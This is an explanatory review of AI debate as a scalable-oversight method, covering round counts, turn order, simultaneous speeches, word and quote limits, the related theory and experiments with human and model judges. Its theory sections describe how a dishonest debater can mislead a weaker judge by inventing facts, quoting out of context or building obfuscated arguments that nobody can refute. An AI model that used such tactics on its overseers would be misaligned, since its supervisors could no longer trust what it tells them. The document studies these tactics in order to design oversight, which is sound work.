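# Rounds, turn order, simultaneous speaking and length limits in AI debate experiments

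## What is a debate experiment, and which parts of its format can be changed?

In an AI debate experiment, two debaters argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads their arguments and picks an answer. The debaters are usually two copies of one language model, although some studies have used human debaters. The judge is a person or a weaker model. In most experiments the researchers have an answer key that the judge never sees, so they can count how often the judge picks the right answer.

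*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on vacation. The first answers Alaska, and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might switch sides after each statement, so the winner can depend on when the debate stops. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a debater can refute a lie only if the format leaves room for a reply.

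Debate was proposed as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising a system that knows more, or reasons better, than its supervisor. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and a rater who cannot tell a true answer from one that is only plausible will reward both. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that errors and harmful behaviour become harder to detect as tasks become too difficult for people to evaluate. The problem can arise even without a superhuman model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a developer could naturally use the previous generation of model to grade the next one during training, so the grader would be weaker than the model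 it grades. Debate gives such a grader help from an opponent that has a strong incentive to expose mistakes.

In the AI literature, "debate" can also mean that several models discuss a problem among themselves and take a majority vote, with no outside judge to persuade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from judged debate.

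### How experimenters keep the judge in the dark

Many experiments create the gap between debaters and judge by hiding a text from the judge. The text usually comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test reading comprehension. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English stories and articles, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One question is what a character named Russell fears most, and the correct answer, out of four options, is being lost and alone. For each question, five annotators had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to answer, while others read the whole text with no time limit. The questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the dataset. The untimed annotators also marked the most tempting wrong option, called the "best distractor".

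*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) turned these questions into debates. Both took HARD questions about old science-fiction stories and kept only two answers, the correct one and the best distractor. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, a setup researchers call information asymmetry. Fiction suits this setup because a judge can't use general knowledge to work out what happened in an obscure story from the 1950s.

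A judge in this position depends on what the debaters choose to report, and a debater could make things up. Verified quotes limit this. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a debater marks each quotation, and a program compares it with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The program checks only the wording, so a debater can still quote a real sentence out of context. Irving and colleagues had argued earlier that when agents reveal pieces of a source too large for the judge to read, debate works only if the revealed piece cannot itself be a lie.

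Other experiments hide no information from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions in mathematics, logic and science for which the debaters and the judge see the same material, so the debaters' only advantage is being the stronger model. In the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about scientific and technological developments before non-experts and before less capable models.

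A debate score means little without a baseline, and the standard one is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, with one persuasive source and nobody to contradict it. They give the consultant twice a debater's length limit so that the total text allowed per round is the same in both formats.

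The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, correct or not. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue both sides and averaged the results. An Elo rating, a measure from chess, combines win rates against many opponents into one number. A 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. When two copies of the same model debate, judge accuracy equals the win rate of the copy with the correct answer. If the format favours one seat, accuracy therefore rises when the debater in that seat has the correct answer and falls when it has the wrong one.

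Researchers often make debaters more persuasive without training them by using best-of-N, in which the model writes N candidate speeches and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. The debate format affects this selection. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters wrote at the same time, so the scoring model had to rate candidates before the opponent's speech for that round existed. The researchers used a stock line in its place, in which the opponent simply insists on being right.

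### What the designer of a debate has to settle

A speech is one debater's single contribution to the transcript, and a round is one speech from each side. (Some papers call rounds "turns".) Researchers first choose the number of rounds. Three is common, and Khan and colleagues' reason for it is that a debater can open in round 1, criticise the opponent in round 2 and answer the opponent's criticism in round 3. An opening-only debate stops after the first round and gives researchers a baseline for measuring what later rebuttals add.

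In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes having seen only earlier rounds, while in a sequential debate the second debater also reads the first one's speech from the same round before writing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran both kinds on the same questions. In a sequential debate, someone also has to decide which side writes first.

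Some experiments combine simultaneous and sequential turns. Michael and colleagues had their human debaters write opening statements simultaneously and then take turns, with the judge commenting between rounds. The judge saw a round's two speeches only after both were submitted, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which answer was wrong. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the two sides have different roles. One player writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the other writes a critique. The short variant ends there, after a single sequential round. The longer variant adds half a round, in which the first player writes a rebuttal and so speaks last.

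Display order is the order in which the judge reads the debaters' speeches or answers. It can differ from the order in which they were written and from the order the debaters see. Khan and colleagues showed each debater a transcript with that debater's own speeches on top, while the judge read a separate version.

Experiments can limit both the length of each speech and the amount of text quoted from the hidden source. Speeches have a word limit partly because model judges tend to favour the longer argument whatever its quality. Khan and colleagues allowed each of the two debaters 150 words per round and a lone consultant 300, so a three-round transcript has at most 900 words in either format. In 2026, Carro and colleagues chose a limit of 100 words to hold the attention of human judges. A limit can also apply to only some of the text, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, where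 critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words and the solution had no limit. The limit on quoted text is called the quote budget. Michael and colleagues set it at 250 characters in a speech of at most 750 characters. If both debaters used their full budgets, they would reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round.

Someone also has to end the debate. Usually the researchers fix the number of rounds beforehand. Michael and colleagues left the decision to the judge and put a price on delay. The judge's score was

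log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with even odds scores −1. Under this rule another round is worth its cost only if the judge expects to learn more than a twentieth of a bit from it. The number of rounds in such a debate is partly an outcome, since a judge who is still unsure will tend to ask for more.

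### One question in two formats

For example, two debaters might read an invented story about a cargo ship and then debate the question "Why does the engineer lock the hold?" One argues that she is hiding a stowaway, which is the correct answer, and the other argues that she is containing a gas leak. Each debater gives two speeches.

In the simultaneous version the debate might run as follows.

| Speech | Main claim | Speeches its writer had seen | Reply |
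|---|---|---|---|
| Stowaway side, round 1 | The engineer carries two meal trays to the hold every night | None | Leak side, round 2 |
| Leak side, round 1 | The gauge beside the hold door reads red | None | Stowaway side, round 2 |
| Stowaway side, round 2 | The gauge has been stuck on red since launch | Both from round 1 | Never |
| Leak side, round 2 | The second tray is for the night guard | Both from round 1 | Never |

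Suppose the story has no night guard and the leak side made him up. The stowaway side never gets to say so. But the leak side doesn't get to answer the stowaway side's last speech either, so the two sides are in the same position.

Now let the debaters speak in turn, with the stowaway side first.

| Speech | Main claim | Speeches its writer had seen | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowaway side, round 1 | The engineer carries two meal trays to the hold every night | None | Leak side, round 1 |
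| Leak side, round 1 | The second tray is for the night guard, and the gauge reads red | Stowaway side's opening | Stowaway side, round 2 |
| Stowaway side, round 2 | The ship has no night guard, and the gauge has been stuck since launch | Both from round 1 | Leak side, round 2 |
| Leak side, round 2 | The captain repaired the gauge that morning | All three earlier speeches | Never |

The stowaway side can now expose the invented guard. The leak side then invents a repair, and the stowaway side has no turn left to answer it. The leak side cannot support this claim with a verified quote, because the story contains no such sentence, and a careful judge may discount it for that reason. If the leak side had spoken first, the stowaway side would have had the final speech and could have answered the leak side's last invention.

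In a simultaneous debate of *N* rounds, each side writes *N* − 1 speeches that can respond to the opponent's, and each side's last speech goes unanswered. In a sequential debate, the first speaker can respond in *N* − 1 speeches and the second in all *N*, and only the second speaker's last speech goes unanswered. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this asymmetry might give the second debater an advantage. Adding rounds does not remove the asymmetry, but it makes the one extra reply a smaller share of the debate.

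Three things in the example are also easy to confuse. Speaking order is who wrote first. Display order is whose speech the judge reads first. The answer label is the letter or number given to an answer on the judge's form, such as A for the stowaway and B for the leak. In the simultaneous version nobody speaks first within a round, so an experimenter can print the same four speeches with either side on top and with either answer as A, which makes four presentations of one debate. Khan and colleagues swapped the label and the display order together to counter position bias (a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears), so their swap produces only two of the four.

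In a sequential debate, the experimenter can still swap the labels, but reversing the speaking order means generating a new debate. In the second table, the leak side's opening already answers the speech about the trays, so neither would make sense if the opening were printed first. For this reason, Carro and colleagues did not swap the speeches in their sequential debates in 2025. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a debater called Alice always defends answer 1 and always appears above her opponent, Bob. In the sequential debates, she also speaks first. If a judge leans toward Bob in one of those sequential debates, the cause could be his label, his lower place on the page or his having the last word, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the verdicts alone.

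## What does theory predict about the length and order of a debate?

Theorists treat a debate as a game and ask which answer wins when both sides play as well as they can. In the earliest model, more speeches let the same judge settle harder questions. In later models, this requires the honest side to be able to find the flaw in a false argument, and on some questions the last speaker wins whichever answer is true.

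### Why more speeches help a limited judge

Irving and colleagues represent all possible debates about a question as a tree. Each fork is a choice of what to say next, and an actual debate follows one path from the root to a tip. The full reason for an answer may span the whole tree, which is far too large to read. But if both debaters pick the best available reply at every fork, the path they take is evidence about the branches they passed over. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a professional's move in Go can still count the score at the end and infer who played better.

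Irving and colleagues study what such a judge can settle by replacing the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. With one speech, it can also answer the questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as in sudoku.

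The vacation example shows what a second speech adds. Suppose the traveller can compare any two destinations but can't go through thousands of them. If one agent names Alaska, the traveller still doesn't know whether somewhere better exists. If a second agent may name one rival, a single comparison is enough. Whenever a better destination exists, the second agent names it and wins, so the first agent can win only by naming the best one. In symbols, the first agent wins if

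∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question, *x* and *y* are the two speeches, and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning a win for the first agent. In words, there is a first speech that holds up against every reply.

A third speech adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for every", and each moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. (Irving and colleagues count single speeches, so two of their steps make one round.) A debate with a fixed number of speeches stays at a fixed level. If the number may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Each level contains the one below it, so in this model an extra speech never reduces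 what a debate can settle. Most computer scientists believe that each level is strictly larger than the last, but nobody has proved it.

Counting primes shows how a long debate reaches an answer that the judge could not compute. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. After about 20 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and each doubling of the range adds one more split. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number.

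The argument depends on strong assumptions. Bob has to know which half contains the error, so Irving and colleagues assume both agents have unlimited computing power. Both agents must play optimally, and the judge must apply its rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect real machine learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### The pixel game, and why a claim made in advance matters

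Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both players see the image but the judge, a small neural network, does not. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge has 4 or 6, which makes two or three rounds. Neither can lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player can pick pixels that mislead. The players were untrained search programs. To approximate optimal play, they ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and had full access to the judge.

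In the version with precommitment, the liar names a digit before the first pixel and must keep to it. In the other version, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge chooses any wrong one. The researchers ran both versions with the liar moving first and with the honest player moving first.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
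|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Averaged over both orders, debate with precommitment raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with 4 pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with 6. Without precommitment, the averages were 59.7% and 74.4%. The honest player had to beat every wrong digit even with precommitment, where the judge compares two digits instead of picking one of ten, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the one that worked best for the liar.

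A liar who has not named a digit can switch to any wrong digit that the revealed pixels leave plausible, so the honest player has to rule out nine digits at once with two or three pixels. If the liar names a digit first, the honest player only has to rule out that one. Short debates can work in theory because a claim made in advance reduces the number of arguments the other side must cover. In debates between language models, each side usually has such a claim already, because the researchers assign the answers at the start.

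In all four comparisons, the honest player did better when moving second. The gain was 17.4 and 14.1 percentage points without precommitment (stating a claim at the outset), but about 3 points with it. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player has the advantage because, if the first player had a winning plan, the second could use the same plan by ignoring the opponent's latest move.

The game is weaker evidence about length. The 6-pixel judge was a separately trained network that did better even on random pixels, so the rise from 85.2% to 88.9% combines the effects of an extra round, extra information and a different judge. The rules on what a player may reveal also affected the result. With precommitment, most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed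 players to reveal only nonzero pixels.

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies if one position has an advantage in a natural-language debate. The debaters can speak simultaneously, which makes the game symmetric but may make it noisier or harder to learn. They can also debate twice, reversing the order the second time, but this doubles the judge's reading. Or the disadvantaged side can receive bonus points, as in Go, though this requires a judge who can give graded scores.

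### How many rounds the truth needs

The complexity argument shows only what a debate could settle if it ran long enough. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model of what happens when a debate stops too early.

In their general debate game, two debaters who know the state of the world choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. In the simplest version, called feature debate, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is a quantity that depends on them. A coin toss decides who speaks first, and each speech reveals the true value of one feature. (Debaters have no incentive to lie, because the judge can check one feature and punish a lie.) After *N* rounds the judge has seen 2*N* features and averages the quantity over all the worlds that fit them. The debater whose answer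 is closer to this average wins.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, an *N*-round debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, whatever the opponent does. But for some questions that depend on *N* + 1 features, the error after *N* rounds can be as large as the scale allows.

Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose the question is whether all four of a ship's pumps work, and they do. The honest debater needs four speeches, one for each pump, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. The false answer wins if the debate ends after three rounds and the judge believes working pumps are very rare.

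They describe two other ways for a debate to fail. In an unstable debate, each new fact can overturn the verdict. This happens when the answer depends on whether the number of features with value 1 is odd or even. If the judge expects nearly all features to be 0, every 1 that a debater reveals makes the judge switch from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, and the last speaker wins. In a stalled debate, the dishonest side raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest side must use a speech to present the solution, or several if the problem takes longer to explain away, so the debate has to be long enough to cover the distractions as well as the facts.

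The model also shows when order matters. Suppose that with best play the judge's final estimate is 0.3 when the debater arguing for a low value speaks last, and 0.7 when the debater arguing for a high value does. Every answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is then an equally good choice for either debater, so the debate cannot guarantee an error below 0.2, half the gap. Kovařík and Carey turn this into a test. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But a result that doesn't depend on the order can still be wrong, as in the pump example, where the false answer wins in either order.

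The gap disappears when each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. The weights of the features then add up, so each side presents its strongest evidence and the order makes no difference. If the debaters also lead with their strongest points, the judge can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up in its remaining speeches.

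Extra rounds can also bring diminishing returns. Kovařík and Carey study a variant in which each speech reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. The error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* measures how strongly the answer depends on the features and ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. This bound is *L*/4 after 4 rounds, *L*/8 after 9 and *L*/16 after 16, so halving it takes more rounds each time.

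They also mention a variation in which one debater sees the other's answer before choosing its own, but prove nothing about it. They work out that if the same debater always argues second, that debater should choose at random between the two ends of the gap (0.3 and 0.7 in the example), while the first should aim for the middle on average. A fixed order can therefore change which answers the debaters give, as well as who wins. This matters less when researchers assign the answers.

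### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a real debater may not know which part of an argument is wrong, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is false, even though neither can locate the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which extra rounds help the liar. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them efficiently. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob would have to factor the number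 to know which claim is false. If he guesses, Alice splits the interval he picked and he has to guess again. With *q* claims at each of *d* levels, and one false claim at each level, his chance of guessing right every time is 1/*q*^*d*, or one in a thousand with ten claims and three levels.

An earlier response was to make the debater write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the judge does much less work than either debater. It gives two main protocols for a computation of *T* steps. In the first, Alice states what the computation looks like at its midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this for about log₂ *T* rounds until one step remains. In the second,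 Alice writes down all *T* steps in one speech, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step. For a million steps, the first protocol takes about 20 rounds of shorter speeches, and the second takes one round with a million-step speech. In both, the number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. Bob can find the error in either protocol because he can carry out the same steps himself.

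Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for judgements that people disagree about. For example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and decides to leave out one study. She estimates a 75% chance that a person would call the study clearly flawed. Bob can stop the debate at this or any other step, so its length depends partly on him. If he stops it here, the researchers ask several people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The formal definition describes a simultaneous debate, and covers turn-taking by letting the debaters alternate empty messages. The main limitation is that a person must in principle be able to check the complete argument, so the protocol can't handle questions whose only full justification is too long to write down.

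Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, returns to breaking a claim into parts but gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. This repeats for a set number of rounds, until a human judges the last claim directly. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing from the argument. If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins.

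Brown-Cohen and colleagues also make each round worth more than the one before, so that an honest prover who loses points early can recover them when Bob is later caught in an inconsistency. The number of subclaims has to stay small because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with it.

But the protocol also lets Bob defeat some true arguments by doubting many subclaims slightly. Alice can count on winning only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof with 90 steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 90. The protocol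 therefore suits empirical questions with plenty of evidence better than long chains of deduction.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case Alice loses, or picks a part at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument without knowing where the flaw is. If Alice is lying about the drug studies, at least 15 of the 60 she counts as favourable are not, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed a bare majority of 50 out of 99, Bob would have had to check all 50, but the rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

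Over *d* levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4, that is 1 in 64 for three levels and 1 in 4,096 for six, so deeper debates need many more repetitions. Repeating the debate still takes far less work than checking everything, which would mean 970,299 checks for 99 subclaims at each of three levels. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to human judgements and not to how people reach them. Extra depth added almost no work in the 2018 model because Bob could always see the flaw, but when he can't, each level multiplies the number of repetitions needed.

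### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A judge can decide a long debate correctly after reading only a small part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript combined, to decide correctly. In one protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, where each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. Bob gives the position of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, the step's result and its two inputs. For *m* steps this takes log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits under any protocol. The paper also shows that for every question a debate can efficiently settle, the judge needs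 to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

Speaking order hardly matters in this model, since letting the other side start changes the count by at most one bit. In feature debate, the last word could decide the result because the debate had to stop after a fixed number of rounds, whereas here it can run for as long as the protocol needs. The model also separates the length of the transcript from the judge's effort. In most experiments with language models, the judge reads every speech, so a longer debate means more reading.

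### Prompted debaters and fallible judges

These results describe what happens when debaters play optimally, or when training has brought them to an equilibrium. Most experiments use models that have only been told to argue for an answer. Such a model may miss the best reply or repeat itself, which makes the resulting debate poor evidence about the other debates that were possible. Irving and colleagues hoped, but could not show, that nearly optimal debaters would behave almost as well as optimal ones. Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win sometimes even when the situation favours the weaker side, so a difference in skill could hide an effect of the format.

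Real debates also differ from the 2018 model, in which the debaters follow a single line of argument and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. A judge who reads several points in each speech may not apply that rule. Irving and colleagues worry that if Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, the judge may still be swayed by the moving point even after Alice exposes the misleading one.

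The judges in these models are also better than real ones. The judge in feature debate hears only a limited amount but draws perfect conclusions from it. The 2023 protocols allow for judgements that vary from person to person, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions. None of the theorems covers a judge who gets worse as the transcript gets longer. Irving and colleagues did consider people who could follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. Such a judge is still powerful in theory, but they thought real people might make more mistakes this way. They proposed asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. The debate has not worked if that opinion still swings with every speech at the end.

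The theory therefore gives no single number of rounds for a debate about a hidden story. Feature debate offers a rough guide, if a quoted passage counts as a feature. When the answer depends on two or three passages and each speech can quote one, three rounds give the honest debater enough speeches to quote them all. A fourth would help only if the opponent had forced the honest debater to use a speech on something else.

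## Do more rounds make the judge more accurate?

With untrained debaters, extra rounds have usually made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. Five experiments compared shorter debates with longer ones. None found a significant gain, and one weak judge did clearly worse in the longer debates. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a benefit only when the debaters find good replies and the judge uses them. But several of these experiments used questions that a single good quotation or criticism could settle, so they are weaker evidence about questions where a reply is needed.

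### The first tests, with human writers

The earliest work used human writers, and the judges could search the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelancers to read *QuALITY* stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. An argument could have at most 500 characters, plus one to three story snippets of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge chose their answer, or 50 cents if that answer was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

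The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the snippets, and the story with both snippets and arguments. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers when the dataset was built. On these questions the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Pilot judges did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120, so a lack of reading time probably doesn't explain why adding the arguments didn't help.

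The writers in this study worked separately, so they could not point out flaws in the opposing arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to help, and they tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten professional writers read the existing arguments and wrote counter-arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers to its masters unharmed, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The opening argument for the wrong answer is that bounty hunters would want their captives unharmed. A counter-argument quotes the ship's machine telling the passengers that its masters only want to question and examine them.

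Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the openings and again after the counter-arguments. In a control condition, they saw only the snippets that came with each set of arguments. Judges could abstain, and the scoring at first made this worthwhile when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

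| Abstain if less than | Judges saw | Correct after openings | Correct after counter-arguments | Wrong after openings | Wrong after counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Snippets | 74.8% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| 60% sure | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| 75% sure | Snippets | 63.3% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 75% sure | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

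The second round didn't reduce the share of wrong answers in any row. Under the stricter rule, correct answers rose by 4.1 percentage points after the counter-arguments, compared with 3.4 points when the judges saw only the new snippets. In both cases the judges abstained less often. Excluding abstentions, the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the scoring rule.

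These judges could look things up in the story, so they depended on the debaters less than a judge who never sees it. Each side's opening and counter-argument came from different people, and nobody could answer the counter-arguments, so the study tests only a single round of replies.

### When the judge decides how long to continue

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the judge end the debate, with a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t* that takes off 0.05 for every extra round. Suppose that a judge of the cargo-ship debate is 80% sure of the stowaway. If the judge stops now, the expected score, leaving out rounds already paid for, is

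0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72.

The judge thinks another round has a 75% chance of producing a quote that raises its confidence to 90%, and a 25% chance of producing a rebuttal that lowers it to 50%. The expected score after that round is about −0.60, before subtracting the 0.05 penalty for the round. The gain of 0.12 is larger than the penalty, so the judge should continue. If the judge expects to end up at either 85% or 75%, with equal chances, the gain is only about 0.01 and the judge should stop. The penalty is small enough that a round certain to reveal the answer would be worth having until the judge is more than 99% sure.

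The researchers recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. They also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued before human judges.

| Format | Sessions | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Bits gained per round | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 | 74% |
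| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 | 80% |

The bits measure how far the judge's probability moved towards the correct answer, on the same logarithmic scale as the score. Human debate was the only format in which the average round added more to the judge's score than the penalty for that round took away. In the other three formats, the average judge would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% probability at the start and stopping there.

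Some of the judges' errors also came in debates they ended early. Of the human debates in which the judge was wrong, 25% ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8% ended as soon as the judge changed sides, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait one more round in both situations. However, the judge was wrong in only about 25 human debates, so these percentages represent about six and two debates. They also don't show that stopping early caused the errors. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, judges who stopped then were as accurate as the rest.

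Comparing accuracy in short and long debates doesn't show whether extra rounds help, because the judges chose the length, and an unsure judge has more reason to continue. Suppose there are 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. On the easy questions, a quote in the first round makes the answer clear, and the judges stop there with 95% accuracy. On the hard questions, the judges would be right 55% of the time after one round, so they continue for three more and reach 75%. The short debates then have higher accuracy than the long ones, even though the extra rounds raised accuracy on the hard questions by 20 points.

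The opposite bias is also possible, since a judge misled by a clever opening may stop at once. The judges reported a probability at every turn, so a researcher could follow each debate from round toround, but this would show only how further rounds affected judges who wanted them. To measure the effect of a round in general, the experimenter has to set the length and run short and long debates on the same questions.

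### Setting the number of rounds in advance

Khan and colleagues ran debates between language models, mostly keeping the number of rounds at three while varying the debaters and judges. They built 20 debaters from four base models, made them more persuasive with methods such as best-of-N, and paired them in a tournament. The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the debater. Among judges who could not read the story, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time and humans 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any debate. Judges were also most accurate with the most persuasive debaters, which suggests that persuasion helps the correct side more than the incorrect one.

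In a separate test, they ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as the debates grew longer, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Longer debates also contained more words, so the test can't separate the effect of extra turns from that of extra text. With 400 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is roughly two percentage points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

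The researchers kept three rounds for their other experiments anyway. Three rounds left time for criticism and a defence, let a human judge ask questions twice in the interactive version, and prevented the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had seen. Human judges turned out to be equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

Because judge accuracy did not improve with more rounds, Khan and colleagues infer that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive as rounds continue. Another of their results suggests the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo picked the best of each debater's 16 candidate speeches and estimated the probability that each candidate would persuade the judge. From round to round, this probability fell for the incorrect debater and rose for the correct one.

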